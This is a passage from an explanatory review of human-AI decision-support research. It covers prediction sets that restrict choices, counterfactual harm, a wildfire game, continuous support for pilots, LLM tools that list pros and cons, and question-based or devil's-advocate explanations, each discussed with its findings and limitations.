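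The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Cresswell and colleagues hid the model's probabilities, so a list of three looked the same whether the model's confidence was high or low. Zhang and colleagues showed probabilities beside the top ten, which gave participants another way to judge the model's uncertainty. Conformal sets are most useful when such probabilities are missing or misleading, as they were for the distorted images. The sets' formal guarantee does not cover those images, because they differ from the past cases used to set the threshold, though coverage happened to stay high in this experiment.

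Lists of possible diagnoses have also helped clinicians. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) cites a study of a Google tool that suggests possible skin conditions from a photograph and the patient's history. Doctors and nurses who used it improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases.

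### Lists that people must choose from

If people may ignore a list, they have to judge when to ignore it, which is the problem they already had with recommendations. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested a stricter design in which people had to choose from the list, called a prediction set. They also tested a lenient version, in which people could click "Other" and pick any category. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted noisy images into 16 categories such as dog, truck and oven.

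With the strict version, accuracy is the product of two numbers:

accuracy = coverage × share of right answers when the right answer is on the list

Suppose an AI alone is right 80% of the time. If its lists include the right answer 90% of the time, people must choose correctly from 89% of those that include it to match the AI alone. If the lists include the right answer 98% of the time, people need only 82%, but the lists are longer and the choice is harder. The designer has to find the list length at which people end up with the right answer most often.

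Testing every possible threshold on people would take a long time, so Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assumed that someone who finds the right answer in a long list would also find it in a shorter one that still contains it. If so, researchers can use one person's answer to infer how they would have done with many other thresholds. With 120 past images, there are up to 120 thresholds to compare, and about seven well-chosen tests are enough to get a result for all of them. Researchers can't check the assumption directly because a person can see an image for the first time only once. But people were more accurate with shorter lists on average, except on very easy images, which is what the assumption predicts.

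People did better with the strict version at every setting that gave competitive results. When they chose answers outside the list in the lenient version, they evidently lost more right answers than they gained. To support this explanation, the researchers counted right answers given when the list omitted the right category and wrong answers given when the list included it. The wrong answers were always more common. This count is weaker evidence than the difference in accuracy, because it includes wrong answers chosen from the list, which were also possible in the strict version.

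### The cost of removing options

The strict version sometimes rules out the right answer. If a doctor would have correctly diagnosed strep throat but the list offers only flu and cold, the tool has caused a mistake. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez call this counterfactual harm. Under the same assumption about shorter lists, the rate of harm is the share of cases in which the person would have been right alone and the right answer is not on the list. A hospital could therefore use doctors' unaided diagnoses to estimate this harm before anyone used the tool.

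For example, suppose doctors working alone diagnose 76% of patients correctly and the lists omit the right illness for 10%. If the omissions are unrelated to how hard patients are to diagnose, the lists will leave out an illness the doctor would have correctly diagnosed alone for 7.6 in every 100 patients. The real figure would probably be lower, because people and models tend to make mistakes on the same cases, as they did in Cresswell and colleagues' experiment.

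The researchers give designers a way to cap this harm, but a strict cap can lower accuracy. In their tests on noisy images, every setting that removed any options caused some harm, and the most accurate settings exceeded a 1% cap. The researchers also counted all mistakes as equally bad, although leaving pneumonia off a list of possible diagnoses would matter far more to a hospital than leaving off a cold.

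### Fighting a wildfire with fewer choices

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the strict design to a series of connected decisions. In the experiment, 1,600 people played a game in which a fire spreads through a forest of 100 tiles. At each step, the player put out one burning tile. An AI scored all the burning tiles, and the tool let the player choose only from those that scored close to the best one.

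A single number set how close a score had to be. At one extreme the player had to accept the AI's choice, and at the other they could pick any burning tile. With the best setting, players did about 30% better than people playing without help and 2.3% better than the AI alone, by a measure based on the number of tiles that caught fire. The difference from the AI was small but statistically significant (p = 0.01).

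This is complementary performance with an AI that was much better than the people, which earlier experiments seldom achieved. But the researchers tried dozens of settings, including ones equivalent to the AI alone and the person alone, so the best setting could hardly do worse than either. Choosing the best result from many also tends to exaggerate its advantage. A hospital could use the same procedure, but it would have to try different settings on real decisions and track how each turned out, and unlike in the game, a bad setting could harm patients.

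### What forced choice means for the case for control

Miller's argument that people should stay in control implies that they will decide better if they can choose which options to consider. But in the image experiment, people did worse when they had more freedom, which counts against the idea that control generally improves decisions.

It is weaker evidence about the people Miller had in mind. The participants were online workers who got 76% of the images right without help, while the classifier got 85%. Someone who chose an answer outside the list was usually overruling a more accurate classifier and had no extra information to justify it. A doctor may have information that an AI lacks, and the wildfire paper gives conversations with patients as an example. If a conversation suggests an illness that is not on the list, the strict version stops the doctor from acting on it.

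A doctor who is allowed to choose only between flu and a cold could also reasonably refuse responsibility if the patient turns out to have pneumonia. A hospital could let doctors choose a diagnosis outside the list if they gave a reason, which would discourage careless choices and allow informed ones. The lenient version did not require a reason, so the experiment does not show how well this would work.

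In almost all of this research, a person gets one list and gives one answer. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) makes the same point about earlier studies and examines back-and-forth exchanges instead. Real decisions often develop this way, as pilots' decisions do.

### Supporting pilots before they have to decide

When a passenger falls ill or a system fails, pilots may have to divert to another airport. If a tool gives no help until the emergency and then recommends an airport, the pilot has to work backwards from the recommendation to the reasons for it. In the 1994 flight-planning experiments, several pilots who were given a suggested route worked out alternatives but still went back to the suggested one.

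In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared this arrangement with what they call continuous support. During the normal part of the flight, a continuous support tool draws attention to facts about nearby airports that could matter later, such as worsening weather. When something goes wrong, the pilot already has a picture of the situation and can reason forwards from it to a choice. The researchers discussed realistic diversion scenarios with four pilots, then used them to test the designs with 32 other professional pilots.

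Continuous support helped pilots consider matters the system didn't cover. Combined with recommendations, it also led to faster decisions. This suggests that a recommendation narrows people's thinking less if they have had time to form their own view, and may then be a quick way to check that view. But the forward reasoning was easily disrupted. The pilots' comments suggested that they mainly wanted help gathering information quickly.

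The study's strength is that its participants were experts doing a task from their own work, unlike most participants in the experiments on evaluative AI. Its main weakness is its small size, since 32 pilots are too few to detect modest differences between several designs. Faster decisions are also not necessarily better, and there is often no single best airport for a diversion against which to check the pilots' choices.

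Pilots who receive continuous support may learn to ignore the tool's messages, because most flights land where planned and nearly all of the messages would turn out not to matter. Those pilots would then lose the benefit in an emergency. A short experiment could easily miss this problem, so researchers would have to follow pilots over many routine flights to find out whether it happens.

### Language models that list pros and cons

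Language models can also present the evidence for several options in conversation. In *An approach to Evaluative AI through Large Language Models*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues built such a tool on Miller's framework. A classifier first gives a probability for every option. Three explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, then score how much each feature of the case counts for or against each option, on a scale from −1 to 1. The tool labels scores above 0.1 as pros, scores below −0.1 as cons and the rest as neutral. The language model describes the results and answers questions about them.

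The tool also reports how far the three methods agree. If two call a feature a con and one calls it neutral, the user sees a consensus of 77%. This number is easy to misread. The measure is meant to be 0% when opinions split evenly between the two extremes, but the paper's formula would give 42%. If one method called a feature a pro, another a con and the third neutral, the consensus would be 61%. Even full agreement would show only that the methods describe the classifier in the same way, and the classifier could still be wrong.

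Ermellino and colleagues tested the tool with 50 people, who all sorted the same online post into one of four topics. The post came from the same collection as the Christianity and atheism posts in Ribeiro and colleagues' demonstration. Atheism was the right topic, and 88% chose it, while the rest chose Christianity. When asked to rate on a four-point scale whether the tool could help people make informed decisions, 68% gave one of the top two ratings.

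These results provide little evidence about whether the tool improved anyone's judgement, because participants could read the post themselves and there was no group without the tool. Participants also read ten prepared exchanges instead of asking their own questions, so the study did not test the exploration that is central to Miller's idea. The researchers acknowledge that the output can become overwhelming when there are many options and features. A table of evidence has the same problem, but a reader can scan a table faster than a conversation.

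### Explanations in the form of questions

A tool can also present its information as a question. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, with 204 people who judged whether statements on divisive social topics were logically valid. Some participants had no help, some read the AI's explanation, and some read a question based on the same information.

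Suppose someone reads the statement "My neighbour fell ill after retiring early, so early retirement makes people ill." An AI system could explain that one case cannot support a general claim, or it could ask whether one person falling ill shows that early retirement causes illness. With the question, the reader has to work out the answer.

People who got questions were significantly better at recognising flawed arguments than people who got explanations or no help. The result resembles Gajos and Mamykina's finding that people learned more about food when they had to draw the conclusion themselves.

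However, the AI in this experiment was always right. A question based on a mistaken analysis would direct people to the wrong part of an argument, and the experiment does not show how many would notice. The task also suited questions unusually well, because everything needed to judge an argument's logic is in the argument. Once people looked at the right step, they could check it for themselves. By contrast, asking a doctor whether a cold would explain a patient's high fever helps only if the doctor knows the answer.

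In *A Beautiful Mind*, Koon (2025) argues that language models could bring this kind of prompting to many more people. Courses in critical thinking reach few people, who often fail to apply what they learn to new problems. A language model can apply the same techniques to the article or decision in front of someone. Koon sees it as an advantage that such a tool does not tell people what is true. But the tool still chooses which claims to question, and someone who sees five objections to one article and none to another will probably infer which to believe.

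### AI that argues back

Some tools go further and argue against a view directly. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested a language model that played devil's advocate in groups making decisions with advice from a separate AI. The language model argued against that AI's recommendation in some groups and against the majority opinion in others. The researchers found some evidence that groups relied on the advice more appropriately when the language model argued against the recommendation. Having a devil's advocate usually did not make the task feel like much more work.

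A devil's advocate that opposes every recommendation gives no sign of which ones are wrong. When the AI is usually right, as in the invented flu example, the devil's advocate helps only if its arguments are much more convincing against wrong recommendations than against correct ones. Language models can argue well for false claims, so this condition is hard to meet.

In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people judged applications for graduate study and discussed their disagreements with the AI, which could revise its answer in response. They relied on this tool more appropriately, and did better at the task, than people with a conventional explainable AI assistant. The researchers describe the evaluation as exploratory. The design still gives people the AI's answer, but lets them challenge it with information the AI lacks.

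*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two AI assistants with 21 participants who were making investment decisions. With one assistant, participants first wrote down their plan and their reasons, and the assistant responded to these. The other assistant recommended what to do. The first fitted better into people's thinking and led to slightly better results, although the sample is too small to put much weight on a slight difference. The second took less effort to use and gave people more ideas that were new to them. A tool that starts from someone's own reasoning may therefore miss a good option that they never thought of.
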